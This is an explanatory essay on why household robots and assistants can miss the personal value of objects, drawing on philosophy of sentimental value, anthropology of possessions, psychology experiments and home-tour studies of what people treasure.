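# How household agents could recognise personal value that objects do not visibly show

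## What is personal value, and why can a household agent miss it?

Personal value is the worth an object has to a particular person because of its history with that person, beyond its use, beauty or price. Most homes hold such objects, such as inherited tools, a pebble from a beach or a baby's first socks. The people who live there usually know which objects these are, but a guest often does not, and a machine that tidies or clears out the home has even less to go on. Anthropologists, psychologists and philosophers have written about how people come to treasure ordinary things, while roboticists and computer scientists work on machines that act on what a household wants. Both bodies of research are relevant to what such a machine can infer about a possession from the outside.

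In *AutoTopography*, Petrelli, Whittaker and Brockmeier (2008) asked people to lead them round their own homes and explain the objects that mattered to them. One participant began with a broken mug they had bought while working in publishing in London. They remembered that it "cost a lot of money" and felt like an indulgence. The mug then stood in the kitchen of their first house. Nearly twenty years later, it reminds them of a fulfilling period in their career, of London and of that house. They will never use it again, but said "I can't quite bear to throw it away", adding that the attachment was there "for some reason".

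In a camera image, the same mug is damaged crockery that looks cheap and easy to replace. The guess about its price is wrong, and the image doesn't show the job, the city or the first kitchen. A household agent is a robot or software assistant that can move, alter, discard or delete a household's belongings or files. If one had to clear the cupboard going only by what it could see, the broken mug would be the obvious thing to throw out. Discarding is an irreversible action, meaning that nobody can undo its effect, so it would be too late for the owner to object the next morning.

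### What sets personal value apart

In *On Sentimental Value* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the philosopher Gaïa Vu Ngoc distinguishes the worth of keepsakes from their price, usefulness and beauty. A treasured object may also be expensive, useful or lovely, but it isn't treasured for those qualities. A broken watch may still be precious. A grandmother's necklace matters because it was hers, so an identical one in a shop would not have the same value. Vu Ngoc also describes a study that asked people which three things they would save from a burning house. Many named papers, money or a computer, but about a third of the answers were photographs, gifts, heirlooms and similar items.

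Legal ownership is also distinct from personal value. People own many things they would readily replace, and a child can treasure a cup that legally belongs to their parents. A robot that has correctly identified the cup's owner can tell whom to ask about it, but not yet whether the cup matters.

The most common kind of personal value is sentimental value, which comes from an object's link to a loved person, a relationship or an important experience. Fletcher (2009), in *Sentimental Value*, gives the fullest definition. An object has sentimental value if and only if it is valuable for its own sake because people or animals owned, used, gave or received it within a relationship of family, friendship or romantic love, or because someone used or acquired it during a significant experience. The mug's sentimental value comes from a significant experience, as its history involves no loved person.

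Fletcher admits that the definition does not explain why such relations produce sentimental value in some cases and not in others. A household agent that knew where everything in the house came from, including who gave each present and when, would still not know which presents the owner treasures and which the owner keeps only out of politeness. The owner's current feelings are an unreliable guide too. Fletcher argues that an object can keep its sentimental value after a romance has ended and the former partners have grown indifferent to each other, and that people cherish reminders of the dead even when they know the reminders make them less happy.

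Philosophers had trouble accounting for this sort of worth because they tended to divide value into two kinds. G. E. Moore, whose work shaped the field, recognised instrumental value, which a thing has as a means to something else, and intrinsic value, which depends solely on the thing's own nature. The value of a keepsake fits neither description. Christine Korsgaard pointed out that this division conflates two questions: whether people value a thing as a means or for its own sake, and whether its value comes from its own properties or from its relations to other things. When these questions are treated separately, an object can be valuable for its own sake because of its relations.

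Anthony Hatzimoysis (2003) was wary of this solution. Korsgaard's examples included handsome china and enamelled frying pans, which people value for their own sakes, but only if they are useful. Hatzimoysis objected that broken ivory combs and sea pebbles have sentimental value but no use. He agreed that people value such objects for their own sakes but preferred the term "complete value", because a keepsake is neither the final point of any activity nor an ultimate ingredient of human well-being. Fletcher (2008), in *On Hatzimoysis on Sentimental Value*, replied that Korsgaard's scheme lets value depend on many relations besides usefulness, and that "final value", the usual term, just means the opposite of instrumental value. Much of this disagreement is about terminology, but the combs and pebbles matter for a household agent because they show that an object's lack of use is no evidence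 that it is worthless.

Tucker disagrees more fundamentally in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, denying that sentimental value is final value at all. On Tucker's view, final value is impartial, so a thing that has it makes the world better regardless of who is judging. Sentimental value exists only for someone. One person can love what another hates, but the same object cannot be both good and bad from an impartial standpoint. Whether or not this is the right theory of final value, it describes a shared home well. In Petrelli and colleagues' tours, one woman kept her grandmother's perpetual calendar in her study and said her husband would ask why on earth she kept it. An agent could not find a single value that the calendar has for the whole household.

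A household agent should go by what a person treasures, even if the attachment seems foolish. Whether the person ought to treasure it is their own business. Vu Ngoc discusses a theory on which a keepsake has sentimental value only if love or admiration for the person behind it is warranted, and objects with the case of Jeanne, who treasures mementos of someone she loves out of all proportion, or someone morally reprehensible. The theory implies that her mementos have no sentimental value, however much they matter to her, so it is the wrong test for deciding what to leave alone in her house. On Fletcher's account, other people have only a modest duty toward such objects. They should not destroy or damage them, but they need not pay for their upkeep or repair.

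### Why an exact duplicate does not replace the object

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen carried one eraser throughout his academic career. He wrote that he would hate to lose it even if he could have another of the same off-round shape and dingy colour. "I want my eraser, with its history," he wrote (quoted in Matthes, 2013, *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*). Psychologists have run experiments on this preference for originals.

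Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, used the eraser to distinguish two ways of valuing a thing beyond the amount of value it contains. In personal valuing, someone values a thing because of its special relation to them. In particular valuing, someone values it as the particular valuable thing it is, whether or not they have such a relation to it. For example, if a stranger finished a good painting five minutes ago, there is already a reason not to scrape off the pigment to make a slightly better one. Particular value attaches only to things that are good in themselves, so it gives a reason to keep the painting but little reason to keep a worn eraser or a broken mug, which depend on personal value instead.

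Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's collected essays, puts particular value into symbols. Let x and y be the intrinsic values of an existing thing and its proposed replacement, and let Δ(x) be the extra weight the existing thing gets for being the one that exists. Replacement is then justified only if

y − x > Δ(x).

Bader objects that the replacement, once it exists, also acquires an extra weight Δ(y), which could cancel the bias towards the old thing. This is a difficulty for particular value. The objection is much weaker against personal value, because a new mug lacks the twenty years of history that the old one has with its owner.

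Fletcher offers two considerations against the view that a keepsake is only a device for producing pleasant memories, while doubting that any argument can refute it conclusively. If the view were right, an agent could photograph the mug, store the picture and throw the mug away. First, people refuse to exchange a treasured object for something that would give them slightly more of the same pleasure. Second, when they do give one up for a much larger benefit, they reasonably regret it, which would make no sense if they had only swapped a smaller amount of a good for a larger amount of the same good.

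Windsor's *Keepsakes* uses the example of a wartime photograph of a grandfather. A reproduction preserves the image and the sense of contact with him that the image gives, but not the print that the family handled and passed down. A software assistant that scanned the print and recommended recycling the paper would be advising the family to throw away the keepsake.

Not every old object is irreplaceable. Matthes calls an object meaningfully irreplaceable only if no substitute would be valuable in the same way. If several heirlooms matter simply because they belonged to the same great-grandmother, one can stand in for another. Windsor makes the same point with two prints of the grandfather's photograph that have always been kept in the same album. Matthes thinks that someone who treats every object they have ever touched as a relic is making a mistake about value. So an agent cannot safely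 assume that everything with a past is irreplaceable, and it can work out which objects are interchangeable only if it knows what the owner values them for.

### What an agent has to work with

A household agent that is to do more than follow explicit orders needs some form of preference inference, which means working out what people want from evidence such as their actions or the state of their home. A common way to represent the result is a reward function, a formula that scores states of the world by how much a person wants them. The formula does not take in the world whole. It works on features, the measured properties of a state, and gives each feature a weight. In its simplest form, for a state s,

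R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + …

where each f is a feature and each w its weight.

A toy score for the kitchen cupboard could add 1 for each free place on the shelf and subtract 2 for each damaged item. Throwing out the broken mug would then raise the score by 3, because it frees a place and removes a damaged item. Swapping the mug for an intact one would raise the score by 2, and swapping it for one broken in exactly the same way would leave the score unchanged, even though the owner loses the same thing in all three cases.

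No choice of weights would help with the last swap, because two physically identical mugs get identical scores as long as the features describe only the present physical state of objects. Cohen's complaint about the duplicate eraser therefore applies to any reward function that uses only such features. A designer can add a feature for history, such as whether the mug from the London years is still in the house, so that the formula can represent the loss. But the agent still has to find out which mug that is and how much weight its survival deserves, and it can't learn either from a photograph of the cupboard.

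A household agent can correctly identify a broken ceramic mug and still miss its personal value. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot asked to "put my cup back". The robot may recognise every cup on the table and still not know which one the speaker means or where it goes. The paper reports that current models that combine vision and language can identify objects and their general meaning, but cannot reliably infer such person-specific knowledge from appearance alone. Hu and colleagues list an object's emotional value as a separate item of that knowledge, alongside ownership, placement and habits of use.

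### Misread, slow to show, or never visible

A cue is anything observable, such as placement, wear or handling, that could indicate personal value. Agents can make different kinds of mistakes with cues, and the remedies differ.

Sometimes an object visibly shows its personal value, but the agent misreads it. Petrelli and colleagues visited a home where a faded café receipt for two hot chocolates in Buenos Aires, dated Christmas Day 1997, hung on display. The couple had made the trip before they knew that a baby was on the way. Years later they found the receipt in a guidebook and framed it. The frame strongly suggests that somebody cares about the receipt, but an agent that judges objects by type may still class it as an expired receipt. Better perception and better knowledge of why people frame things could correct that error.

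Other value shows only over time. One family's shell collection looks like any holiday decoration on a single visit, but a record of the past six years would show them adding to it after each holiday. To recognise this value, the agent needs a longer memory more than better vision. Even a long record can miss value that forms later. Vu Ngoc notes that things from a former home or an old daily routine can become deeply sentimental in retrospect, even if they stirred no feeling at the time. An owner may truthfully say today that an object means nothing to them and still miss it in ten years.

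Some personal value never shows in the object. Petrelli and colleagues remark that nobody can look at a café bill or a teapot and infer why it matters to its owner, and Windsor likewise holds that one cannot usually tell by looking what a keepsake is a keepsake of. Both claims are about the story behind an object, but an agent needs only to know that the object matters. The husband who could not see the point of the calendar could see that his wife kept it, and he could have left it alone for that reason. The broken mug was also kept, but keeping an object is weak and ambiguous evidence that it matters, since another participant in the home tours kept boxes of what they called junk because sorting them would take ages.

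One household used a grandmother's teapot every day. Nothing about the teapot itself shows its personal value, and an agent that watched the family for a year would see them make tea in it just as they would in a teapot that meant nothing to them. The agent would keep it because it is useful, and order a new one when the spout chipped.

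## How do ordinary objects come to matter to people?

Somebody presumably bought the grandmother's teapot in a shop and would have been just as happy with another from the same batch, but the family who inherited it would not accept a substitute. Anthropologists, consumer researchers and psychologists have proposed several explanations for this change. A few involve something happening to the object that a camera could record, such as wear or a repair, but most involve a change in what people know, believe or feel about it.

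### Taking a thing off the market

In *The Cultural Biography of Things* (1986), the anthropologist Igor Kopytoff described how people turn commodities into singular things. He called a thing a commodity when people can exchange it for something of equivalent value, so that its price makes it comparable with everything else on sale. People make a thing singular by withdrawing it from exchange and treating it as one of a kind, as governments do with monuments and public land and families do with heirlooms. This change can be reversed. In Kopytoff's central case, slavery, a captive was a commodity when sold, then acquired a place and relationships in a new household, but the owner could still sell them again. Collections can also return to the market, because making them singular makes them valuable and so gives them a price.

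Kopytoff suggested asking where a thing came from, what career it has had, and what happens when it is no longer useful, as a biographer would ask about a person. Among the Suku of what was then Zaire, a hut lasted about ten years. It began as the home of a couple or of a wife and her children, later housed guests or a widow, and ended as a shelter for goats or chickens until termites brought it down. A hut's condition matched its stage of life, so anyone who knew the sequence could tell one from the other. Few things in a modern kitchen follow such a sequence, and when a family decides that it would never sell a teapot, the pot itself does not change. Kopytoff's account also describes what it means for a thing to be singular better than it explains why one pot becomes singular and another on the same shelf does not.

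The anthropologist Annette Weiner, who studied exchange in the Pacific, argued in *Inalienable Possessions* (1992) that groups keep certain things because those things carry the group's identity, and give others away partly in order to keep the first. *The Ties That Bind* (Gloyn, Crewe and colleagues, 2018), a history of what families keep, quotes her description of such objects as "imbued with intrinsic and ineffable identities of their owners". Among Samoan fine mats, one of Weiner's cases, an old, patched mat can rank above new ones because of the people and events in its past. The mat's age is visible, but its rank depends on someone knowing and telling that history.

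Curasi, Price and Arnould (2004), in *How Individuals' Cherished Possessions Become Families' Inalienable Wealth*, applied Weiner's idea to middle-class families in North America and followed objects across generations. They made the comparison cautiously, listing "perhaps, family heirlooms" after national treasures and tribal lands as examples of inalienable things. They distinguish a possession that one person cherishes from one that relatives together regard as irreplaceable, sacred and not for sale. Whoever holds such an heirloom is its caretaker more than its owner. If a household agent asks the current holder whether it may dispose of a great-grandmother's clock, the holder's consent may not settle the matter for the rest of the family.

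A family can also feel bound to keep an object after forgetting why it mattered. In E. M. Forster's *Howards End* (1910), the Schlegel siblings have to take a marble-topped chiffonier with them when they move house because "their mother had set store by it, they could not remember why". If an agent asked them why it mattered, they could not say, and the agent might wrongly conclude that nobody would miss it.

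Objects passed down through generations sometimes show signs of it. Gloyn and colleagues explain that archaeologists of medieval Britain look for objects much older in style than the layer in which they lie, and for wear, breakage, repair and alteration that point to more than one generation of use. A latrine in Winchester from the late fourteenth or early fifteenth century contained a tankard and two jugs made in France between about 1280 and 1330, so someone had kept them for two or three generations. This method can show that people kept an object for a long time, but not why. The Winchester vessels were highly decorated, and a family could have kept them for their looks. Other heirlooms were meant to be turned into something else. In a tenth-century will, a woman named Wynflaed left her grandson a cup so that he could use its metal to enlarge his arm ring. Comparing photographs from before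 and after would show only that the cup was gone.

### Part of the self, part of a relationship

The consumer researcher Russell Belk argued in *Possessions and the Extended Self* (1988) that people regard some of their belongings as parts of themselves. Belk took from Jean-Paul Sartre the idea that people make a thing part of the self by controlling it, creating it or coming to know it. Belk added contamination, in which something of a person seems to rub off on the things they use. If this is right, losing such a belonging should feel like losing part of oneself, and burglary victims whom Belk questioned did report a sense of invasion and violation. This is some evidence for the idea, but a break-in is frightening even when the burglar takes nothing dear to the victim. The consumer researcher Joel Cohen objected in *An Over-Extended Self?* (1989) that the concept was too loose to explain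 much, because it was hard to distinguish possessions that are part of the self from those that are simply important to their owner.

Belk describes several ways objects come to matter to people, and some leave more visible traces than others. Making a thing leaves tool marks or uneven stitches, and years of use can wear a handle to the shape of a hand. Knowing a thing well leaves almost no trace, because someone can know every detail of a picture they have never touched.

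The anthropologist Daniel Miller put more weight on relationships between people. His book *The Comfort of Things* (2008) consists of thirty portraits from households on and around one street in South London. George had almost nobody in his life and lived in a flat with almost nothing beyond basic furniture. The Clarkes' house was full of family and of things with family histories, including their Christmas decorations. Miller concluded that people who are close to their things are usually also close to other people, which contradicts the common complaint that possessions take the place of relationships. Thirty selected portraits can make this conclusion plausible, but they can't establish how often it holds.

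In *Loss and Material Culture in South London* (2009), Miller and Fiona Parrott described how people on the same street used objects after a death or a separation. Bereaved people can't control when someone dies, but they can control how quickly they part with that person's things. A household agent that emptied the wardrobe in an afternoon would take this control away from them, even if it kept every item they would eventually have chosen to keep. Miller found clues more in the arrangement of whole rooms than in marks on single objects, and needed long conversations with the residents to interpret them.

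### What a few minutes of ownership can do

Owning a thing seems to raise the value people put on it, even before they have any history with it. Economists call this the endowment effect. In an experiment by Jack Knetsch (1989), 76 people received a mug and could swap it for a chocolate bar, and 89 per cent kept the mug. Of another 87 who received the chocolate and could swap it for a mug, 90 per cent kept the chocolate. Of 55 people who started with neither and chose between them, 56 per cent took the mug.

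Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) measured the effect of ownership in money. In one of their experiments, people who owned a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while people choosing between receiving a mug and receiving cash valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups would go home with either a mug or money, so the difference seemed to come from how they saw the exchange. The researchers favoured loss aversion as the explanation, meaning that owners experience giving up the mug as a loss, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size.

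Others dispute that loss aversion makes sellers demand more for a mug than buyers will pay. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) suspected that participants misunderstood the pricing procedure. When they gave people training, practice rounds and anonymity, the gap disappeared. Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2009) accepted that the gap is real but denied that loss aversion causes it. They gave some buyers a mug and then asked what they would pay for a second, identical one. These buyers were not giving up a mug, yet they offered about as much as sellers demanded. Morewedge and colleagues concluded that owners value a thing more because they associate it with themselves.

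This last experiment also shows that the endowment effect is very different from attachment to an old eraser or a broken mug. The buyers valued even a second copy more highly, whereas someone with a keepsake wants that particular object. Some attachments may start with ownership, but the experiments provide little evidence of what another twenty years would add. The effect leaves no visible trace on the mug, which looks as new as the ones in the box.

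### Why children refuse the copy

Many young children have a toy or blanket that they insist on taking to bed. In surveys of American and Dutch mothers, close to 60 per cent of young children had such an attachment. Hood and Bloom (2008), in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, used these objects to test whether children would accept an exact copy. They showed children aged three to six a scientific-looking machine that could supposedly copy anything. The machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and a hidden accomplice supplied the replicas.

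In Hood and Bloom's experiment with a copying machine, children were less willing to accept an identical replacement for an attachment object than for another favourite toy. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, a quarter refused to let the machine copy the attachment object at all, and most of the others wanted the original back. Hood and Bloom take this to mean that children believe the object has some property that a machine cannot copy. A more modest reading is that a four-year-old may doubt that the machine can reproduce a blanket's smell, or may not want to let go of the blanket near a strange device.

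A second study avoids some of these difficulties because the children had no previous contact with the object. Six-year-olds saw a metal goblet and its copy. Some heard that the original was special because it was silver, others that it had once belonged to Queen Elizabeth II. The children thought the silver goblet and its copy were worth the same, but they valued the royal goblet more than its copy. Both groups saw the same goblet, so only the story could have made the difference. The children had no relationship with the Queen, so the study is evidence that history can give an object value, but only indirect evidence about personal value.

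The university's account also describes a girl in Bristol who lost a toy called Mouse. Someone's mother knitted a replacement from a photograph. The girl was delighted with it, but she noticed the difference and never became as attached to it. One anecdote about an imperfect copy proves little, but it is probably closer to what would happen if a household agent ordered a new Mouse.

A toy that a child sleeps with every night usually shows its personal value in flattened fur and missing eyes, but a perfect copy would have the same wear. If the children believed the machine could make such a copy, then they wanted something that comes with the wear, not the wear itself.

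### Touch, and the idea of a residue

One candidate for that further property is contact with a person. Psychologists use the term "contagion" for the belief that some immaterial essence of a person passes into the things they touch. *Celebrity contagion and the value of objects* (Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom, 2011) compares this explanation with two others. People might value a celebrity's belongings only because the things remind them of someone they like, or because they expect to be able to resell them.

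Their first experiment had 245 participants, of whom 217 remained after exclusions. Each had to name a living person who was incredibly moral, incredibly immoral or a mixture. Half had to name a celebrity and half someone they knew. They then rated how much they would like to own that person's sweater, watch and gloves. *Revisiting celebrity contagion and the value of objects*, a replication plan by Chan, Jin and colleagues, calculates the effect sizes. The owner's morality accounted for roughly 22 per cent of the variation in how much participants valued the items, and fame for about 5 per cent. Morality also affected how much participants wanted to touch the person or the item, while fame had a very large effect on how much demand they expected from other people. The original experiment found no sign that the preference for a good owner depended on fame. This matters here because an acquaintance's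 gloves are much more like an ordinary keepsake than a film star's are.

The second experiment, with 455 participants, varied how much contact a celebrity had had with a sweater. People imagined bidding for a sweater that had belonged to a celebrity they admired or despised. Some read that it had been one of the celebrity's favourites, others that the celebrity had never opened the box. More contact made people keener to buy an admired celebrity's sweater. It made them less keen to buy a despised celebrity's sweater, although that effect was small and could have been chance. Other participants read about market demand instead, and high demand made the sweater more attractive whoever had owned it. Resale value therefore cannot explain why the effect of contact differed between admired and despised celebrities.

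Newman and Bloom (2014), in *Physical contact influences how much people pay at celebrity auctions*, found a similar pattern in three estate auctions. The more contact people expected a well-liked owner such as John F. Kennedy to have had with an item, the higher the final bids. For disliked owners such as the fraudster Bernard Madoff, more expected contact went with lower bids. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the pattern disappeared for items that sold for over $10,000, which were mostly jewellery. In a follow-up, 435 volunteers said they would pay substantially less for an admired celebrity's sweater if it were sterilised first, and more for a despised celebrity's.

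It is still uncertain how robust these findings are. When Chan and colleagues wrote their plan in 2024, they knew of no published direct replication of the 2011 experiments. They proposed to repeat the first two with 1,200 people, and PCI RR, a service that reviews study plans before any data exist, has accepted the proposal in principle. They left out the third experiment because it relied on subtly priming participants with an idea, a technique that has a poor replication record.

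If people believe in a residue, it matters which part of the object holds it. Marchak and Hall (2017), in *Transforming Celebrity Objects*, asked people what a celebrity's belongings were worth after someone had rebuilt them from other parts or materials. Only objects containing material that the celebrity had directly touched kept their extra value. People seemed to think that the essence stays in that material and does not spread to new parts. On that view, an agent that replaced the worn wooden handle of a dead father's chisel would remove the part that mattered most, even though the blade is what makes it a chisel.

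No instrument could find an owner's essence in a jumper, but the jumper can hold real traces of them, such as their smell and the stretched shape of their elbows. A robot that puts a dead person's jumper through a hot wash may treat these traces as dirt and creases. The wash counts as irreversible even though the jumper comes out clean and undamaged.

### Objects as proof

Some keepsakes matter because they connect their owner to an event. Grayson and Shulman (2000), in *Indexicality and the verification function of irreplaceable possessions*, used the idea of an index from semiotics, the study of signs. An index has a real connection with what it stands for, as a footprint has with a foot, whereas a drawing of the foot only resembles it. Grayson and Shulman proposed that irreplaceable possessions are indices of moments in a person's life, and that owners use them to confirm that those moments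 happened. Their two studies supported this.

The idea that a keepsake is proof of an experience explains why a pebble from another beach, even a prettier one, can't replace the pebble someone brought home from a holiday. The other pebble was not there. The idea also suggests why people keep receipts and ticket stubs, which are good evidence but otherwise poor souvenirs. However, a pebble doesn't show which beach it came from, so it confirms the holiday only for someone who already remembers. Perhaps "proof" is too strong a word in such cases, and the owner has only the assurance of holding something that was really there.

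The visible traces on these objects vary widely. The café receipt from Buenos Aires has a printed date and a letter has the writer's handwriting, but the pebble has nothing. Even an object with clear traces may be kept out of sight. Gloyn and colleagues cite the British autobiographer Allan Jobson, whose father kept a few of his own mother's letters in a locked box beside his workbench, where nobody else saw them until after the father's death.

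### Why it lasts when the object wears out

People soon get used to most of what they buy, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. Yang and Galak (2015) ran seven studies comparing how happy people were over time with products of high and low sentimental value. People adapted more slowly to products with more sentimental value. The products' usefulness faded, but their sentimental value usually did not.

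Yang (2014), in a proposal for the dissertation behind this work, explains the result by treating happiness with a product as a weighted sum. One way to write it is

H(t) = w·F(t) + (1 − w)·S

where F(t) is the enjoyment that comes from the product's features, which declines with time t, S is its sentimental value, which stays roughly constant, and w is the weight on features. The more sentimental value a thing has, the smaller w becomes, so the decline in features counts for less.

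In an invented example, someone owns two identical bicycles, one they bought and one that was a present from a loved person, and enjoyment of the features falls from 8 to 2 for both. If the bought bicycle has a feature weight of w = 0.9 and a sentimental value of S = 1, happiness with it falls from 7.3 to 1.9. If the present has w = 0.4 and S = 8, happiness with it falls only from 8.0 to 5.6. Sentimental value helps by adding a part that does not fade and by reducing the influence of the part that does.

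Yang's dissertation, *Sentimental Value and Its Influence on Hedonic Adaptation* (2015), also found that sentimental value depends on how many associations an item has with an important person, event or time. Families can add to these associations just by talking, without changing how the item looks. In one of the autobiographies that Gloyn and colleagues use, Jo Stafford remembers evenings in the 1950s when her mother took family snapshots out of a biscuit tin and told the stories that went with them.

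This mechanism makes appearance a worse guide to an object's value each year. A household agent can see all the scratches and faults that accumulate, but not the personal value, which has stayed the same. The object therefore looks most like rubbish when nearly all of its remaining worth is personal.

### Americans, Nigeriens and Indians

Most of these experiments took place in the United States or Britain, and people elsewhere may not form attachments in the same way. In *My Favorite Things* (1988), Melanie Wallendorf and Eric Arnould asked Americans in the Southwest and people in Niger about their favourite objects and photographed them with those objects. The objects' own characteristics did not explain most of the attachment in either country. Americans more often gave personal memories as the reason for their choice, while in Niger the objects' meaning had more to do with social status.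 In the American photographs, people stood closer to objects that reminded them of other people or of experiences than to objects they simply enjoyed.

If an agent's designers had learned about attachment only from American homes, the agent might look for mementos in a Nigerien home and pay too little attention to possessions that give their owner standing among neighbours. The visible signs of value also differ, because other people have to be able to recognise a possession that confers status, whereas a memento can matter to its owner even when it is kept in a drawer.

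Hood, writing in *Boston Review*, describes the preference for originals over copies as a bias that permeates human attitudes. *Individualism and the Extended-Self* (2014), a study by Nathalia Gjersoe, George Newman, Vladimir Chituc and Hood, qualifies this. American respondents valued authentic objects connected with a particular person, such as a sweater or a work of art, more than Indian respondents did. The two groups did not differ over authentic objects with no such connection, such as a dinosaur bone or a moon rock. Gjersoe and colleagues think that more individualistic cultures place more value on traces of unique people. That would fit the results, but the two countries differ in many other ways that could also explain them. The study also asked about the belongings of people whom respondents did not know, so it does not show that Indian families care less about a grandmother's things.

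### Plush toys, a chatbot and a retired robot

Recent studies look at attachments that are only a few years old. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deco*, interviewed nine adults aged 20 to 32 who had each been attached to an object for at least six months. Five of them valued the particular object and its past, so an identical one could not have replaced it. These objects included a plush seal that had accompanied its owner through internships in several countries and a stuffed dog that a woman's partner had sewn in memory of her dead pinscher. For three others, the object gave access to a story or represented a relationship, as did a Pokémon toy that a man had bought with his partner. The last participant squeezed a plush aubergine to relieve stress, and another of the same form would have worked as well.

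The seal and the aubergine are both soft toys that their owners bought for themselves. The type of object does not show that only one of them is replaceable. The study had nine participants from university circles, so it cannot show how common each pattern is. It also included only people who could explain why their object mattered, which would exclude attachments that people feel without knowing why.

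Jiang and colleagues went on to build an app that turns a treasured object into a digital companion, and 17 people used it for a week. Some of them came to see the physical object as more alive. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Conversing with Objects toward Fluid Human and Artificial Identities during Life Transitions*, tried something similar with 12 international students who had recently moved to the Netherlands. For two weeks a chatbot played the role of objects the students had with them, and the conversations led them to reflect on their memories and on who they were becoming. Both trials were short, but they raise the possibility that a software assistant could add to the personal value of the things it is helping someone to sort. Any such change would be recorded in the chat log but would not be visible on the object.

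A machine can become a keepsake. Luka is an owl-shaped robot that reads picture books aloud to preschool children. In *The robot that stayed*, Zhao and McEwen (2025) returned to families in the Toronto area four years after a study of how they used it. The children were now between seven and ten and had outgrown its lessons, yet 18 of the 19 families still had the robot. Twelve families described affection for it or treated it rather like a living thing, and eleven stressed what it stood for, such as the time when a child learned to read. In Scimex's *When retired robots become part of the family*, Zhao quotes a parent who said "we couldn't throw it out". Another parent told the researchers that they couldn't do so because it felt like throwing away a gift, not because they thought the robot was alive.

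Families probably became attached to the device for several reasons at once. They had owned it for years, it was linked to a child's early life and, unlike a mug, it had eyes and a voice. When one family let the battery run down, their nine-year-old son cried that they had killed him. A household agent could cause the same distress by switching off an apparently unused device to save electricity.

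The robot Luka showed more visible signs of being valued than most objects people care about. Families usually displayed it on a shelf or desk, and many charged it regularly. One had put a doily under it. But fourteen families still used it, for example to play music or amuse a younger sibling, so charging it was not always a sign of affection.

The one family that no longer had the robot gave it to a younger cousin when they moved to a smaller flat. The mother said her daughter had seen it more as a tool than as a friend. Zhao and McEwen's paper is inconsistent about this household, because it also says the same family had a handmade name plaque above the robot and quotes the mother calling it a reminder of how her daughter learned to read. Either the family numbers are mixed up or the attachment was stronger than the move suggests. The mother said the girl stopped using the robot after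 she started school, and the family kept it for about another year, mostly because the mother felt bad about throwing it out and it looked cute in the room. That year it stood in a child's bedroom, much as it did in the homes where children called it a friend.

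## How much personal value is invisible to an outsider?

A visitor to the girl's home could not have told whether the family treasured the owl-shaped robot or had just not got rid of it yet. Several research teams have visited people at home and asked which of their belongings matter to them and why. None of these studies measured what share of those belongings an outsider would fail to recognise as important, but they show what kinds of objects people choose, where they keep them and how much else is in the house, which is enough for a rough estimate.

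### What Chicago families called special

The largest set of reasons people gave for finding things special comes from interviews in 1977, described in *The Meaning of Things* (Csikszentmihalyi and Rochberg-Halton, 1981). The interviewers spoke to 315 people from 82 families in Chicago and the neighbouring suburb of Evanston. Each family included children, parents and at least one grandparent. Half the families were upper-middle class and half lower-middle class. The interviewers visited people at home and asked which things there were special to them. People named 1,694 things, a little over five each, with an answer like "my plants" counted as one thing.

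Furniture came first, with 36 per cent of people naming at least one piece. Visual art followed at 26 per cent and photographs at 23 per cent. Books, stereos and musical instruments each reached 22 per cent, televisions 21, sculpture 19, and plants and plates 15 each. These ten categories covered only about half of all the objects, and the rest fell into 31 other categories.

A stranger can guess why someone would keep a family photograph much more easily than why they would keep a chair. One woman valued two upholstered chairs because they were the first that she and her husband had bought, and she had sat in them with her babies. Another valued a clumsy epoxy copy of the Venus de Milo because she had won it at a sales demonstration and was proud of the work that had earned it.

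The researchers recorded 7,875 reasons and sorted them into eleven classes. They published a full breakdown for nine kinds of object, which covers 2,930 of the reasons. When the figures for those nine are added up, 35 per cent of the reasons concerned memories, relatives or friends, 18 per cent concerned physical qualities or style, and only 3 per cent concerned usefulness. Most of the rest concerned the owner's sense of self or the experiences the object provided, such as listening to music. Even for pictures, only about a quarter of the reasons concerned appearance.

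All 99 combinations of the nine kinds of object and the eleven classes of reason occurred at least once. One person, for example, cherished a television for the memories it brought back. Some combinations were much more common than others, so the kind of object is a clue to why someone values it, but it never rules out a reason.

These percentages are shares of reasons and cannot be converted into shares of objects. People gave more than four reasons per object on average, so a single chair could count under memories, family and style. "Special" is also broader than personal value, because the interviewers let it cover things that were only useful or enjoyable. Nearly half of the children named a stereo, and many of them would presumably have been happy to replace it with a better one.

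Some of the most revealing objects came up late in the interviews. A successful lawyer described most of his possessions with indifference until the interviewer asked which was the most private. He then led the interviewer to the basement and took a trombone out of an old chest. He had played it at college, and he still played it down there when his responsibilities got too much. An elderly man insisted that things only had to be useful, comfortable and cheap. Near the end, he pointed to two black porcelain panthers that had been in full view on the mantelpiece and said he admired the animals for their hidden strength.

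People's own statements could also mislead. One grandfather cried while talking about a snapshot of himself and his two brothers from some fifty years earlier, then said he wouldn't feel bad if it were destroyed. The picture had lain around the house until his wife put it on the television set. Depending on the day, he might have agreed if an agent had asked to throw the picture out.

### What parents chose on a tour of their homes

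The home tours by Petrelli and colleagues, in which the broken mug appeared, were smaller, but the researchers recorded where each object was. Sixteen parents of young children, from 12 families, took part. The researchers asked each parent to choose three objects related to their own life in each of three kinds of room: public rooms for visitors, family rooms such as kitchens and dining rooms, and personal rooms (bedrooms and studies). The participants chose 159 objects in total.

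| Kind of object | All rooms | Public | Family | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artwork | 28% | 44% | 38% | 15% |
| Everyday mass-produced things | 28% | 25% | 33% | 27% |
| Functional things no longer in regular use | 20% | 11% | 9% | 29% |
| Photographs | 16% | 17% | 18% | 15% |
| Idiosyncratic things | 8% | 3% | 2% | 14% |

The everyday things included a golf tee, a ladder and a coffee machine. The disused ones included a stereoscope and a set of measuring glasses. The idiosyncratic ones included a lead bullet, a jar containing a father's ashes and a dog's collar tag whose finder thought of ringing the number on it one day.

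About half of the chosen objects were in personal rooms. Disused and idiosyncratic things made up 43 per cent of the choices there, compared with 14 per cent in public rooms. An agent that had learned to recognise keepsakes in living rooms would expect pictures, and would be poorly prepared for the contents of a bedroom drawer. It would also get a one-sided view of the household's feelings, because people kept no objects linked to sad memories in public rooms.

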